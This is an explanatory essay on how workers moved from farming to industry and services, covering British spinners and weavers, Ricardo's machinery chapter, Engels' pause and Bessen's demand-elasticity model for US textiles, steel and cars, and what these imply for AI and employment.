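# What Past Shifts of Workers Between Farming, Industry and Services Show About AI and Jobs

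## What it means for a sector to absorb or shed workers

Structural transformation is the long-run movement of a country's workers from farming to industry to services as the country grows richer. In the United States, farming employed almost two workers in three in 1850 and about one in seventy in 2025. Machines and better methods removed most of the need for farm labour, and later for much factory labour, yet far more Americans have jobs now than when the movement began. Some people infer from this history that workers whom artificial intelligence (AI) replaces will find other work, as farm and factory workers or their children did. Others expect AI to do the new work too.

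A sector absorbs labour when it takes on workers, including those other sectors no longer need. It sheds labour when the number of people it employs falls. In his 1971 Nobel lecture, Simon Kuznets listed the shift between sectors among six characteristics of modern economic growth. Sen (2023), in *Varieties of Structural Transformation*, identifies two main explanations for this shift in the research: output per worker grows faster in some sectors than in others, and people change what they buy as they get richer.

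### The three sectors

Most long-run statistics divide the economy into sectors much like the primary, secondary and tertiary ones Colin Clark used in 1940. *The employment shift to services* (Urquhart, 1984) applies a version of this division to the United States. Its farming sector includes forestry and fishing, its industry sector, which it calls goods-producing, consists of mining, construction and manufacturing, and its services sector is everything else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sector employment shifts around the world* (2012) counts transport, communication, public utilities, trade, finance, government and paid work in private homes as services. The boundaries are partly convention, since some statisticians have put mining with farming, and others have put transport and utilities with industry.

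Sector employment figures classify people by their employer's line of business, regardless of their occupation. A bookkeeper in a car factory counts as a manufacturing worker. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American manufacturers employed 5.2 million people in production occupations and 5.6 million in managerial, financial and professional ones. If the car maker closes its accounts department and hires an accounting firm instead, industry loses jobs and services gain them, although the work is the same. Historical Statistics of the United States, a reference compilation, attributes part of the growth of services to this kind of outsourcing.

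The table below gives each sector's percentage of American workers. The figures up to 1979 come from Urquhart's series, those for 2000 from *Civilian Employment by Industry and Country*, and those for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey. The last column gives the employment rate, the share of adults who have a job, from the Bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*.

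| Year | Farming | Industry | Services | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 64.5 | 17.7 | 17.8 | – |
| 1870 | 50.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 | – |
| 1900 | 38.0 | 30.5 | 31.4 | – |
| 1920 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 37.7 | – |
| 1940 | 18.3 | 33.1 | 48.6 | – |
| 1952 | 11.3 | 35.5 | 53.3 | – |
| 1967 | 5.3 | 34.7 | 60.1 | 57.3 |
| 1979 | 3.6 | 30.2 | 66.3 | 59.9 |
| 2000 | 1.8 | 22.0 | 76.2 | 64.4 |
| 2025 | 1.4 | 17.0 | 81.6 | 59.7 |

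The early rows are rough. Through 1940 they count "gainful workers", people who reported an occupation whether or not they were working at the time, and census-takers missed many married women who worked on family farms. Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966) puts farming's share in 1850 at 54.8 per cent, almost ten points below the official figure. A McKinsey series in the World Economic Forum's *This is what 150 years of US employment looks like* puts it at 60 per cent. By 1910 Lebergott's figure (31.4 per cent) is within a point of the official one (32.1). Statisticians also changed the industry codes between the later rows, so a difference of a point there means little, but the direction of change is the same in every series.

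### Jobs, output and output per worker

For any sector in any year,

jobs = output ÷ output per worker.

Suppose 100 workers each make 10 chairs a week, and a new machine lets each of them make 20. If customers go on buying 1,000 chairs a week, the sector needs only 50 workers and sheds the other 50. If they buy 2,000, all 100 workers stay. If they buy 3,000, the sector needs 150. So a sector whose labour productivity (output per worker) is rising adds jobs only when its output grows by a larger proportion than its productivity. That depends heavily on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand.

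All of these combinations occur in practice. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that American mining raised its output by about 15 per cent between 2015 and 2025 while its wage and salary jobs fell by a quarter. Output per job therefore rose by about half. Farms raised output by about 9 per cent with 1 per cent fewer employees, not counting self-employed farmers. Utilities produced 6 per cent more with 8 per cent more jobs, by the Bureau's count, so output per job fell slightly. Over the whole economy, output grew by 24 per cent and jobs by 11 per cent.

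The identity linking a sector's employment to its output and productivity is arithmetic and doesn't by itself explain why employment changes. Output and productivity are not independent, because a rise in productivity usually lowers the price and so raises sales. Output here is what the country produces, which can differ from what it buys, so a sector can lose half its jobs to imports without installing any new machines.

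### How lost jobs can be offset

In the earlier case where customers want only 1,000 chairs and 50 people lose their jobs, other jobs can make up for the lost ones in four ways.

When chairs become cheaper, people may buy more of them, either immediately or as the price keeps falling. Economists call the net change in jobs within the chair industry the own-industry effect.

Industries that buy the product can grow too. When furniture is cheaper, for example, more restaurants open and hire cooks and waiters. A larger volume of goods also takes more people to carry, sell and repair. Urquhart stresses this link when he calls the growth of goods and services partly complementary.

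When chairs get cheaper, households that want no more of them can spend the savings on haircuts or medical care. If the price has not fallen, the gain goes to the owners as profit or to the remaining workers as pay, and it creates jobs elsewhere once they spend it. This effect matters most for goods that people soon have enough of. Urquhart attributes the decline of farm employment to "rising productivity and limited appetites." People who could afford more food bought a little more of it and much more of other things. Jobs that appear in other industries, whether because inputs are cheaper or because incomes are higher, are called spillovers.

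Finally, new technology creates tasks that did not exist before. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, note that nobody could be an electrical engineer before electricity or a software developer before the computer. They draw on work by David Autor and colleagues, who matched patents to the new job titles that American census officials recorded from 1940 onward. Some inventions made workers more productive, widened the range of their work and raised employment, while others took over workers' tasks and reduced employment. From 1940 to 1980, the inventions that took over tasks mainly affected production workers, and those that raised employment mainly affected office clerks. Economists call the loss of tasks to machines "displacement" and the creation of new tasks for people "reinstatement".

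Researchers have estimated that the routes contributed quite different amounts in the United States after 1947. None of them guarantees that the dismissed chair maker gets the new job. Urquhart compared the same people's answers to the official household survey in successive years. Of those who worked in services in 1978, 4.5 per cent had worked in industry the year before and 8.8 per cent had not worked at all. Many of the second group were women taking up paid work. Urquhart cautiously concluded, from only a few years of matched data, that services in that period grew mainly by drawing in people who had not been working, and very little by taking on workers whom factories had let go.

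### Three measures that people confuse

A sector can add jobs for decades while its share of all jobs falls. By Lebergott's figures, farming's share of the American labour force fell from 54.8 per cent in 1850 to 31.4 per cent in 1910, while the number of farm workers rose from 4.5 million to 11.8 million. Farming absorbed workers throughout this period, but more slowly than the rest of the economy.

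Manufacturing also gained workers between 1967 and 1979, growing from 20.7 million to 22.5 million, while its share of employment fell from 28 to 23 per cent. Urquhart calculates that it would have needed 27.5 million workers to keep its 1967 share, and he records the gap as a "relative loss" of five million jobs. Nobody had ever held those jobs, so writers who quote such a figure as a count of factory workers who lost their jobs are confusing a fall in the sector's share of employment with a fall in its number of workers.

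The national employment rate answers a different question, namely whether people have work at all. Shares of employment cannot answer it because they add up to 100 however few people are working. In 2012 services provided about 77 per cent of the jobs in France and 78 per cent in Australia. Yet 50 per cent of French adults had a job, against 63 per cent of Australians, on figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. (Adults here include the retired, so age structure accounts for some of the gap.)

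The same source avoids the problem by dividing up all adults, with those who have no job as a fourth group. From 1980 to 2012 industry's share of American adults fell from 17.3 to 10.1 per cent and farming's from 2.0 to 0.9. Services rose from 39.8 to 47.6, and the group without jobs from 40.8 to 41.4. Services therefore made up for nearly all of the decline, even though the country was still recovering from a deep recession in 2012. The expansion of services looks far larger as a share of jobs alone, rising from 67.3 to 81.2 per cent in *Percent of Employment in Services in the United States*, a series in FRED, the St Louis Federal Reserve's database.

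The national employment rate is also an average, so it can stay almost flat while the rates for different groups move in opposite directions. Between 1985 and 2025 it went from 60.1 to 59.7 per cent, while men's rate fell from 70.9 to 64.8 per cent and women's rose from 50.4 to about 55 per cent.

### Lower pay, shorter hours and leaving the labour force

When demand for labour falls, employment may not fall as much, because wages may fall instead. Workers who cannot find jobs at their old pay take worse ones, and employers hire more people because they cost less, so the employment rate holds up but workers are poorer. Sen describes something close to this in low-income countries. Clothing and footwear factories can train unskilled farm workers on the job, but banks and software firms want at least an upper secondary education. Where there are few factories, the service sector absorbs people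 who leave farming into petty trade or passenger transport, often at low wages.

Hours can fall as well. If the chair makers' output per hour doubles and their working week halves, 100 people still make 1,000 chairs and nobody is out of work. Whether the workers are better off depends on what happens to their weekly pay. Official statistics do not count this as lost employment, since one hour of paid work in the survey week is enough to count a person as employed. Deming and colleagues cite an estimate that since 2000 the American population has grown by about 20 per cent and total hours worked by about 16 per cent, because hours per worker and labour force participation both fell slightly.

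People can also stop looking for work, which removes them from the unemployment rate because the labour force includes only those who have a job or are actively seeking one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent in the year to November 2026. The employment rate also fell, from 59.6 to 59.3 per cent, and the number of adults outside the labour force rose by 2.2 million. A reader who followed only the unemployment rate would have wrongly concluded that the employment rate had risen. Some of the adults outside the labour force had retired or were studying, and the figures do not show that any of them left because of AI.

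### From the record to a forecast

The World Economic Forum's article draws a mild version of the usual inference, that the long series "does provide some comfort" about AI and automation because new jobs have so far replaced the old ones. This view has reasonable support. Deming and colleagues recall that President Johnson set up a national commission on automation in 1964, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to help workers through the expected disruption, but the disruption did not come. The employment rate was 55.7 per cent in 1964 and is about four percentage points higher now, though much of that rise came from women entering paid work.

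Official forecasters still expect the economy to absorb workers, but more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs will rise from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, an increase of 3.5 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent in the previous decade. According to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), the forecasters expect demand for AI to help add 926,700 jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, while several occupations lose jobs. Such projections can be wrong even over a decade with little dramatic change in workplace technology. According to the Bureau's *Industry Projections Evaluation*, forecasters in 2014 expected retail trade to have 10.8 per cent of jobs in 2024 and manufacturing 7.6 per cent. The actual shares were 9.8 and 8.1 per cent.

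A sector's employment equals its output divided by its output per worker. Suppose AI makes some goods cheaper, and households spend the $1 million they save on a service in which each worker produces $100,000 a year. The money pays for ten jobs. If AI has also doubled output per worker in that service, the money pays for five, unless lower prices there bring in enough new customers to make up the difference. If machines can do the whole job, it may pay for none. Tractors raised farm workers' output but did very little for teachers' output, so the money households saved on food could still hire nearly as many teachers per dollar as before. AI, by contrast, may raise output per worker both in the sector losing workers and in the sectors that would have to absorb them.

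Past absorption of workers supports a forecast about AI only if whatever made the receiving sectors grow, and kept them in need of people, still applies. We have to examine each case to learn what those causes were, who got the new jobs and how long the others waited. The earliest case is the British textile trade after 1760, where machines took over spinning and then weaving.

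## Hand spinners, weavers and the first factories in Britain, 1760 to 1850

The first textile machines displaced people in hand trades more than people on farms, because much of Britain's labour had already left farming. Farming employed 36 per cent of the workforce in 1801 (Allen 2009, *Engels' pause*), when the newly mechanised industries were just becoming large enough to affect the national economy. Farming's share of employment in the United States did not fall that low until after 1900. Many other Britons made goods by hand at home, and spinning employed more of them than any other kind of manufacturing.

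### The end of hand spinning

Spinning turns wool, flax or cotton fibre into yarn, which weavers make into cloth. Women and children spun on wheels in their cottages, especially in winter, when farms had little work for them. A merchant supplied the fibre, collected the yarn and usually paid them by weight. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, did this work around 1770.

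The number of spinners is uncertain because nobody counted them at the time. One way to estimate it is to divide the fibre Britain used by the amount one spinner could process, so a slower assumed pace means more spinners. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider used merchants' accounts, workhouse books and similar records to estimate that a spinner normally produced about 2.5 pounds a week, well under the pound a day that writers of the time often quoted. That pace implies between 1.18 and 1.38 million spinners in the 1770s, so Schneider's later figure is cautious.

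The same records show most spinners earning 3 to 4 pence a day. Robert Allen had argued that a full-time spinner's pay rose to about 8 pence before the machines came, which gave inventors a reason to save labour, but Humphries and Schneider found a rise of only about 0.3 per cent a year. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that many of their records come from spinning schools and charities, whose spinners were unusually slow, and that others do not show how many hours the women worked. The two sides disagree about why inventors built spinning machines but largely agree on what a typical spinner earned, since Allen assumes she worked 40 per cent of full time and took home 3.2 pence a day. This money often made up more than a third of a poor family's income, by the historian Craig Muldrew's estimate.

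James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, a small machine that women could work by hand, and Richard Arkwright's water-powered frame both date from the 1760s. Samuel Crompton's mule followed around 1780. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) cites estimates that 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours to spin by hand, 2,000 hours on the first mules and 300 hours on the power-assisted mules of about 1795. The hand-spinning figure must be for very fine yarn, because Humphries and Schneider's ordinary spinner would have spun 100 pounds in forty weeks. Still, Schneider estimates that output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

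Machines took over cotton spinning first, then wool and flax. In the short run, demand for yarn grew far less than output per spinner, and by the early nineteenth century hundreds of thousands of jobs had been lost, according to *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018).

Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources to trace what happened to the women. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and reported spinning in more than half of the places he described, with work for women widely available. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about women's work, and 1,563 replied. Women had little or irregular work in 34 per cent of these parishes, seasonal work in 19 per cent (some parishes are in both groups) and no work in 14 per cent. Among the places Schneider matched across both sources, more than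 40 per cent had spinning in Young's day. None reported it in the 1830s, when half had only little or irregular work for women.

These replies do not count the unemployed, and not every lost job was a spinning job, since demand for labour on arable farms was also falling. But a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, and complaints had begun much earlier. A pamphlet of about 1794, *Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, argued that the men and boys who combed wool might turn to other work, but that a labourer's wife and daughters had to earn at home and now had no work except occasional field work.

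### Who worked in the factories

In the 1790s, the new mills paid roughly twice the long-run average for hand spinning, by Humphries and Schneider's estimate. Few of the displaced women could take the jobs. Hand spinners lived all over Britain, while the early mills stood beside fast rivers in places such as the Peak District and south-western Lancashire. The mills also needed many women and children but few men, so a farm labourer who moved his family there might find work for everyone except himself. Mill owners had trouble recruiting, and many resorted to pauper apprentices, orphans whom parish authorities sent to them. Later, steam power let owners build in towns, where they could more easily hire men to run the spinning mules.

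There were also too few jobs. In the 1851 census, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs that the new technology had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would therefore have had to find other work. Some surely did, but the parish replies suggest that many still had not sixty years after the machines arrived.

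Weaving took in many former hand spinners in the cotton districts of the north, but it cannot have absorbed the displaced spinners in the country as a whole. The economic historian Joyce Burnette notes that it could take ten hand spinners to keep one weaver in yarn, so weaving would have had to grow enormously to employ them all. At its peak, weaving employed about 250,000 people, many of them men, compared with Schneider's figure of 700,000 spinners. Historians used to be more optimistic. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote in 1919 that workers stopped attacking spinning machines after riots in 1779 because any displaced labour was "soon absorbed by an expansion of trade", above all in weaving.

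The women who could find no work came to depend on their husbands' wages, and the parish often had to support the family when those wages were too low. Humphries and Schneider argue that the scale and timing of the loss of spinning suggest women withdrew from paid work in this period because they lacked opportunities. Some other scholars have treated the withdrawal as a choice in favour of housework or leisure.

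### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

For about a generation, weaving absorbed large numbers of workers. Machine-made yarn was cheap, demand for cloth grew as its price fell (as it later did in American mills), and every piece still needed a weaver at a hand loom. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) reports that weavers earned about as much as building labourers around 1770 and clearly more from the late 1790s until after the Napoleonic Wars. At the height of the boom, one British man in ten wove cotton, at two or three times a labourer's pay.

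Those high earnings helped bring about the power loom, which ended them. William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed about 65. It could still compete because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day in a factory, because the women who worked it earned less than hand weavers, and because another new machine prepared the thread in advance, so one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms.

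Allen calculates that at the cloth prices of 1800 to 1814, a power loom making 38 passes a minute would have earned a mill owner 15 per cent a year. Horrocks's loom ran at close to that speed when it came into commercial use. If hand weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, hand-woven cloth would have been about a tenth cheaper, and a power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to pay, a speed not reached until around 1822. Allen doubts that inventors would have spent the extra years on development with no income from it.

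Events in Ulster support this argument. With small changes, power looms could weave linen, yet in the 1840s Irish weavers still wove it by hand, because a man's labour cost only about a shilling a day. After the Famine of that decade reduced the population, wages rose and manufacturers brought in power looms.

A hand weaver in effect earned what was left of the price of the cloth after the cost of the yarn and the merchant's other costs and income. A good weaver finished about two pieces of standard cloth a week, so each shilling off the price of a piece cut his weekly earnings by about two shillings unless yarn became cheaper too. The price kept falling as power looms improved. The looms made about 100 passes of the shuttle a minute by 1836 and about 200 by 1860, while hand weavers could work no faster than before.

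Weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. Power looms probably do not explain the whole fall, since Allen finds that only a small number of firms had them by 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so newcomers could enter the trade and keep pay down. The number of weavers peaked at close to a quarter of a million in the same decade that their pay collapsed. With few other options, they accepted lower pay for years before leaving. Earnings fell further in the 1820s, and employment fell soon after. By the 1840s the power loom had driven most of Britain's cotton hand weavers out of business, more than thirty years after their pay began to fall. At mid-century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a weaver still working by hand. The factories that replaced the weavers employed fewer people, mostly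 women on lower wages.

Opposition to the machines had started with spinning. In 1780 cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" but that machines like Arkwright's were generally "in the Hands of the Rich". The Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had specific complaints rather than a general dislike of technology. Stocking-knitters in the Midlands claimed that employers were using wide frames to make shoddy goods, hiring people who had served no apprenticeship and paying less than the customary rates. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire claimed that new finishing machines would take away their living and that old laws banned some of the machines.

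### Ricardo changes his mind

Most economists of the time thought such fears mistaken. David Ricardo, the leading economist of his day, told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. In 1821 he rejected this view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter first sets out his old reasoning. If a machine quadruples the output of stockings and people want only twice as many, the trade dismisses some workers. But the employer still has the money that used to pay them, and since people's wants have no limit, he will use it to hire workers to make something else.

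Ricardo now saw that the employer might have spent that money on the machine. His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages each year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages.

One year he sets half the workers to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, and he consumes his usual £2,000. That leaves £5,500 for wages instead of £13,000, so he must dismiss more than half of his workers. From then on the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods a year to replace the £5,500 and give him the same £2,000 profit. Total output has halved, but he has lost nothing, so he has no reason to avoid the change. Ricardo concluded that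 workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was not founded on "prejudice and error".

Ricardo also answered his own argument. Machines make goods cheaper, so a capitalist with the same £2,000 can live as well as before and save more. These savings become new capital, which hires workers. Ricardo expected the yearly savings soon to exceed the output the country had first lost. He had also assumed, to make the principle clear, that the machine arrives suddenly. In practice, inventions come gradually and mostly take up new savings rather than money already paying wages. Demand for labour would then keep growing, though more slowly than capital. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

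Nobody knows exactly what changed Ricardo's mind. The economist John Barton had put a similar argument to him in 1817, and he had rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded him. He entered Parliament in 1819, sat on a committee on poor relief, and saw the weavers' protests peak in the year of Peterloo, when troops broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. Other economists were not convinced. In 1830 Nassau Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* still called it a popular error to believe that machinery can reduce the general level of wages, and allowed only two exceptions.

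### Engels' pause

Ricardo's reply depends on how quickly profits become new capital and new capital raises wages. Allen estimated in 2009 that this took about two generations. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, they rose by 90 and 123 per cent respectively. Allen called the earlier period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described English industrialists growing rich on the poverty of their workers.

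Allen measured output using Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's estimates of national income. He measured wages using Charles Feinstein's series of manual workers' average earnings, divided by the cost of living. He multiplied the average wage by the number of workers to get total wages, calculated total rent in a similar way, and counted the rest of national income as profit. By these estimates, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20 to over 40 per cent.

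Allen explains the pause with a model in which output depends on labour, capital and land, and only property owners save. New technology raises the demand for capital, which raises profits. Owners invest part of those profits, but it takes decades to build enough factories, railways and housing. Once capital has caught up, wages rise in step with output per worker. This is close to Ricardo's reply, with a long delay. The model reproduces the history well, but Allen chose some of its settings to match the change in income shares it is meant to explain, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Others blame wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept out cheap foreign grain, for the high price of food. Allen considers these factors incidental.

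Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size and meaning of the gap. He recalculates output growth by Allen's method and gets 39 per cent, not 46. He also notes that the 12 per cent figure for wage growth comes from Feinstein's original series, and that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18 per cent. Other historians find much larger wage gains. The table shows the rival estimates for 1780 to 1840.

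| Estimate | Growth, 1780–1840 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen published it | 46 |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrected it | 39 |
| Real wage, Feinstein's series | 12 |
| Real wage, Allen's cost-of-living index | 18 |
| Real wage, Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35 |
| Real wage, Gregory Clark | 46.5 |

Clark's figures show no pause in wage growth over these sixty years as a whole. Allen objects that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that Clark's series still shows wages stalling for part of the period. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates.

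Crafts also finds that labour's share of income rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, measured using the prices of what Britain produced. Cotton cloth and other exports were becoming much cheaper, while the food and housing that workers spent their wages on were not. An employer's wage bill could therefore keep pace with the value of what he sold even though his workers could buy little more with their pay. Profits gained at the expense of landowners' rents. Crafts thinks wages rose slowly mainly because productivity did. In the fifty years to 1820, output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent, while the population was growing unusually fast.

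Crafts's revision still shows slow growth in living standards up to about 1830, but not a large shift of income from workers to capitalists. Averages also hide how differently workers fared. Allen's figures for Lancashire show that building labourers' real pay rose steadily, farm labourers' hardly changed, and hand weavers' rose steeply and then collapsed. An index of average earnings misses households that lost all their spinning income, so *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) argues that historians must count unemployment when they judge living standards. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning was probably an important reason that women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

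## Why jobs in American textiles, steel and cars first grew and then shrank

The factories that replaced Britain's handloom weavers employed fewer people than hand weaving had at its peak. But American cotton mills added workers for about a century after they began using power looms in 1814, even as each yard of cloth took less and less labour. Employment then fell. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, finds the same rise and fall in steel and car making and explains it by changes in demand. When productivity gains lower the price of a product most people still lack, people buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers. Once people have plenty of it, a lower price brings in few new purchases, and each further gain in productivity reduces employment.

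### A hundred times as much cloth

Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, so a yard of cloth came to need about a thirtieth of the labour. Over the same period, consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If the industry needed 1 unit of labour at the start, then at the end it needed

100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 units.

The number of mill jobs probably grew by more than this, because working hours fell and the mills took over work from households. Bessen's working paper *Automation and Jobs* (2017) estimates that households still made about 9.6 million yards of cotton cloth in 1820. Steel employment grew in a similar way after American producers adopted the Bessemer process, a cheap method of making steel, in 1856. Car employment grew after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913.

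In 1958, American makers of broadwoven cloth (cotton and synthetic fabric woven on wide looms) employed over 300,000 production workers. By 2011 they employed 16,000. Over the same years, the number of production workers in the steel industry fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000.

Faster automation does not explain why employment in these industries stopped growing and began to shrink. Productivity in cotton textiles grew by an average of 2.9 per cent a year from 1820 to 1995. In a short column, also called *Automation and jobs*, Bessen points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew about as fast in the nineteenth century, when employment in those industries was rising, as in the late twentieth, when it was falling.

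### When higher productivity adds jobs

Bessen's model starts with the price. Suppose a mill worker earns $1 an hour and makes 10 yards of cloth in that time. The labour in each yard costs 10 cents. If labour is the only cost and competition stops mills from charging more than their costs, the price *p* equals the wage *w* divided by output per hour *A*:

p = w ÷ A.

A new loom that doubles output to 20 yards an hour halves the price to 5 cents. As in any sector, the labour employed, *L*, is output divided by output per hour. Output here is the quantity that people buy at that price, written *D(p)*:

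L = D(p) ÷ A.

If *A* rises by 1 per cent, the price falls by about 1 per cent. Purchases then rise by ε per cent, where ε (epsilon) is the price elasticity of demand, and the labour needed for each yard falls by 1 per cent. Putting these together,

percentage change in jobs = (ε − 1) × percentage change in productivity.

Rising productivity adds jobs only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent rise in productivity increases employment by about 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it reduces employment by about half a per cent. At exactly 1, the extra demand offsets the labour saved, and employment does not change.

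Rapid automation is therefore not always worse for an industry's workers than slow automation. The elasticity of demand determines whether jobs rise or fall, while productivity growth only determines how quickly. Bessen uses this to answer writers who expect AI to cause unemployment simply because it is improving fast. He adds that faster progress also makes demand stop responding to lower prices sooner.

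The formula depends on producers passing their savings on to buyers. If a mill owner keeps the old price and takes the savings as profit, cloth sales don't grow and the mill needs fewer workers. Over the long run, American prices did follow productivity. Output per hour and the ratio of wages to prices moved closely together in textiles (a correlation of 0.98) and less closely in steel (0.88), where energy and material costs rose sharply after 1974.

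### Why demand stops responding

Jules Dupuit, a French engineer, observed in 1844 that people put different values on different uses of the same good. If stone gets cheaper, existing buyers benefit, and other people start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. Bessen applies this to cloth. In the early nineteenth century, the average adult had one set of clothes, which was worth having even at a high price. As cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set, and later curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, and further price cuts led them to buy little more.

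In the model, a buyer has many possible uses for cloth and buys enough for every use that is worth more to her than the price. The simplest case spreads the values of these uses evenly between 0 and 1. At a price of 0.9 she buys only for the top tenth of uses, and at 0.1 for nine-tenths of them, so she buys 1 − p. If the wage is 1, output per hour is 1 ÷ p. Dividing the cloth bought by output per hour gives

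jobs = p × (1 − p).

| Price | Output per hour | Cloth bought | Jobs | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

As the price falls from 0.9 to 0.5, purchases grow fivefold while productivity grows only 1.8-fold, so employment nearly triples. As the price falls from 0.5 to 0.1, productivity grows fivefold while purchases grow only 1.8-fold, so employment drops back to its starting level. People buy more cloth throughout, even while the industry is shedding workers.

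The elasticity falls as the price falls because a 1 per cent cut becomes a smaller amount, and the demand it adds is smaller relative to what people already buy. At a price of 0.9, a 1 per cent cut is 0.009, which raises purchases from 0.1 to 0.109, an increase of 9 per cent. At a price of 0.1, a 1 per cent cut is 0.001, which raises purchases from 0.9 to 0.901, an increase of about a tenth of a per cent.

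Bessen proves that several common distributions of values (normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform) each have a price above which the elasticity exceeds one and below which it is less than one. An industry whose price starts above this level and ends below it will gain workers and then lose them. Not every distribution has such a price. Under a power law, for example, the elasticity would stay the same as the price fell until buyers had met every use.

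In the model, demand for cloth depends on how long someone must work to afford a yard of it. That time shrinks when cloth gets cheaper or when pay rises.

### How well the model fits

To test the model, Bessen measured how many yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and cars and trucks Americans bought per person, and compared these quantities with output per hour. He assumed the values of different uses follow a lognormal distribution, which has a hump and a long tail of high values. Output per hour was the only explanatory variable in his main estimates. He calculated the price elasticity at the start and end of each series. The last two columns of the table give the results of his formula for these elasticities.

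| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Effect on jobs of 1% more productivity, early | Effect on jobs of 1% more productivity, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +1.13% | −0.98% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +2.49% | −0.84% |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +5.77% | −0.85% |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. The cotton data in his regressions start in 1820, so the 1810 figure seems to come from extending the curve backwards. But the drop is so large that moderate errors would not reverse it.

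How quickly an industry grows also depends on how widely the values people put on its product vary. Productivity rose faster in cotton textiles than in car making, but car employment grew faster. Bessen argues that this happened because the values people put on cars were closer together, so a given fall in price brought in more buyers at once.

The fitted curves account for at least 98 per cent of the variation in consumption per head in all three industries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that both rise for a century will usually fit a flexible curve well. Bessen also tried a plain quadratic curve, not based on any theory of consumers, which accounted for about 98 per cent in cotton and steel and 90 per cent in cars (using the logarithms of the quantities). The data clearly show that the response of demand weakened, but give less support to the idea that it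 did so because people had met their most valuable uses. In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, a related paper, Bessen notes that earlier scholars such as Robert Zevin had also seen the elasticity fall in some industries but attributed it to particular historical conditions. He suggests that the same decline in three industries, at different dates, may have a more general cause.

Another difficulty is that strong sales might change productivity, for example if firms start using less efficient plants to meet a boom. Bessen checked for this by using only the part of productivity growth that the calendar year predicts. His estimates hardly changed for cotton and steel but changed somewhat more for cars. The check cannot rule out other influences on demand that grew steadily over time, such as better roads.

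Bessen's predictions of employment, based on his demand estimates, followed the actual numbers for long periods. The main exceptions before globalisation were the Great Depression, when employment fell below the predictions, and the Second World War, when car makers employed more people than predicted.

### Where imports break the pattern

The predictions fail in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982. Clothing factories and machine makers buy most of the cloth and steel, so demand can move abroad even if the country imports no cloth or steel directly. Bessen includes imported cloth in his measure of American demand, but he cannot count the cloth in imported clothing. American mills lost customers as clothing from China and elsewhere replaced American-made clothing, while imports of cloth itself equalled only about 9 per cent of American production in 2005.

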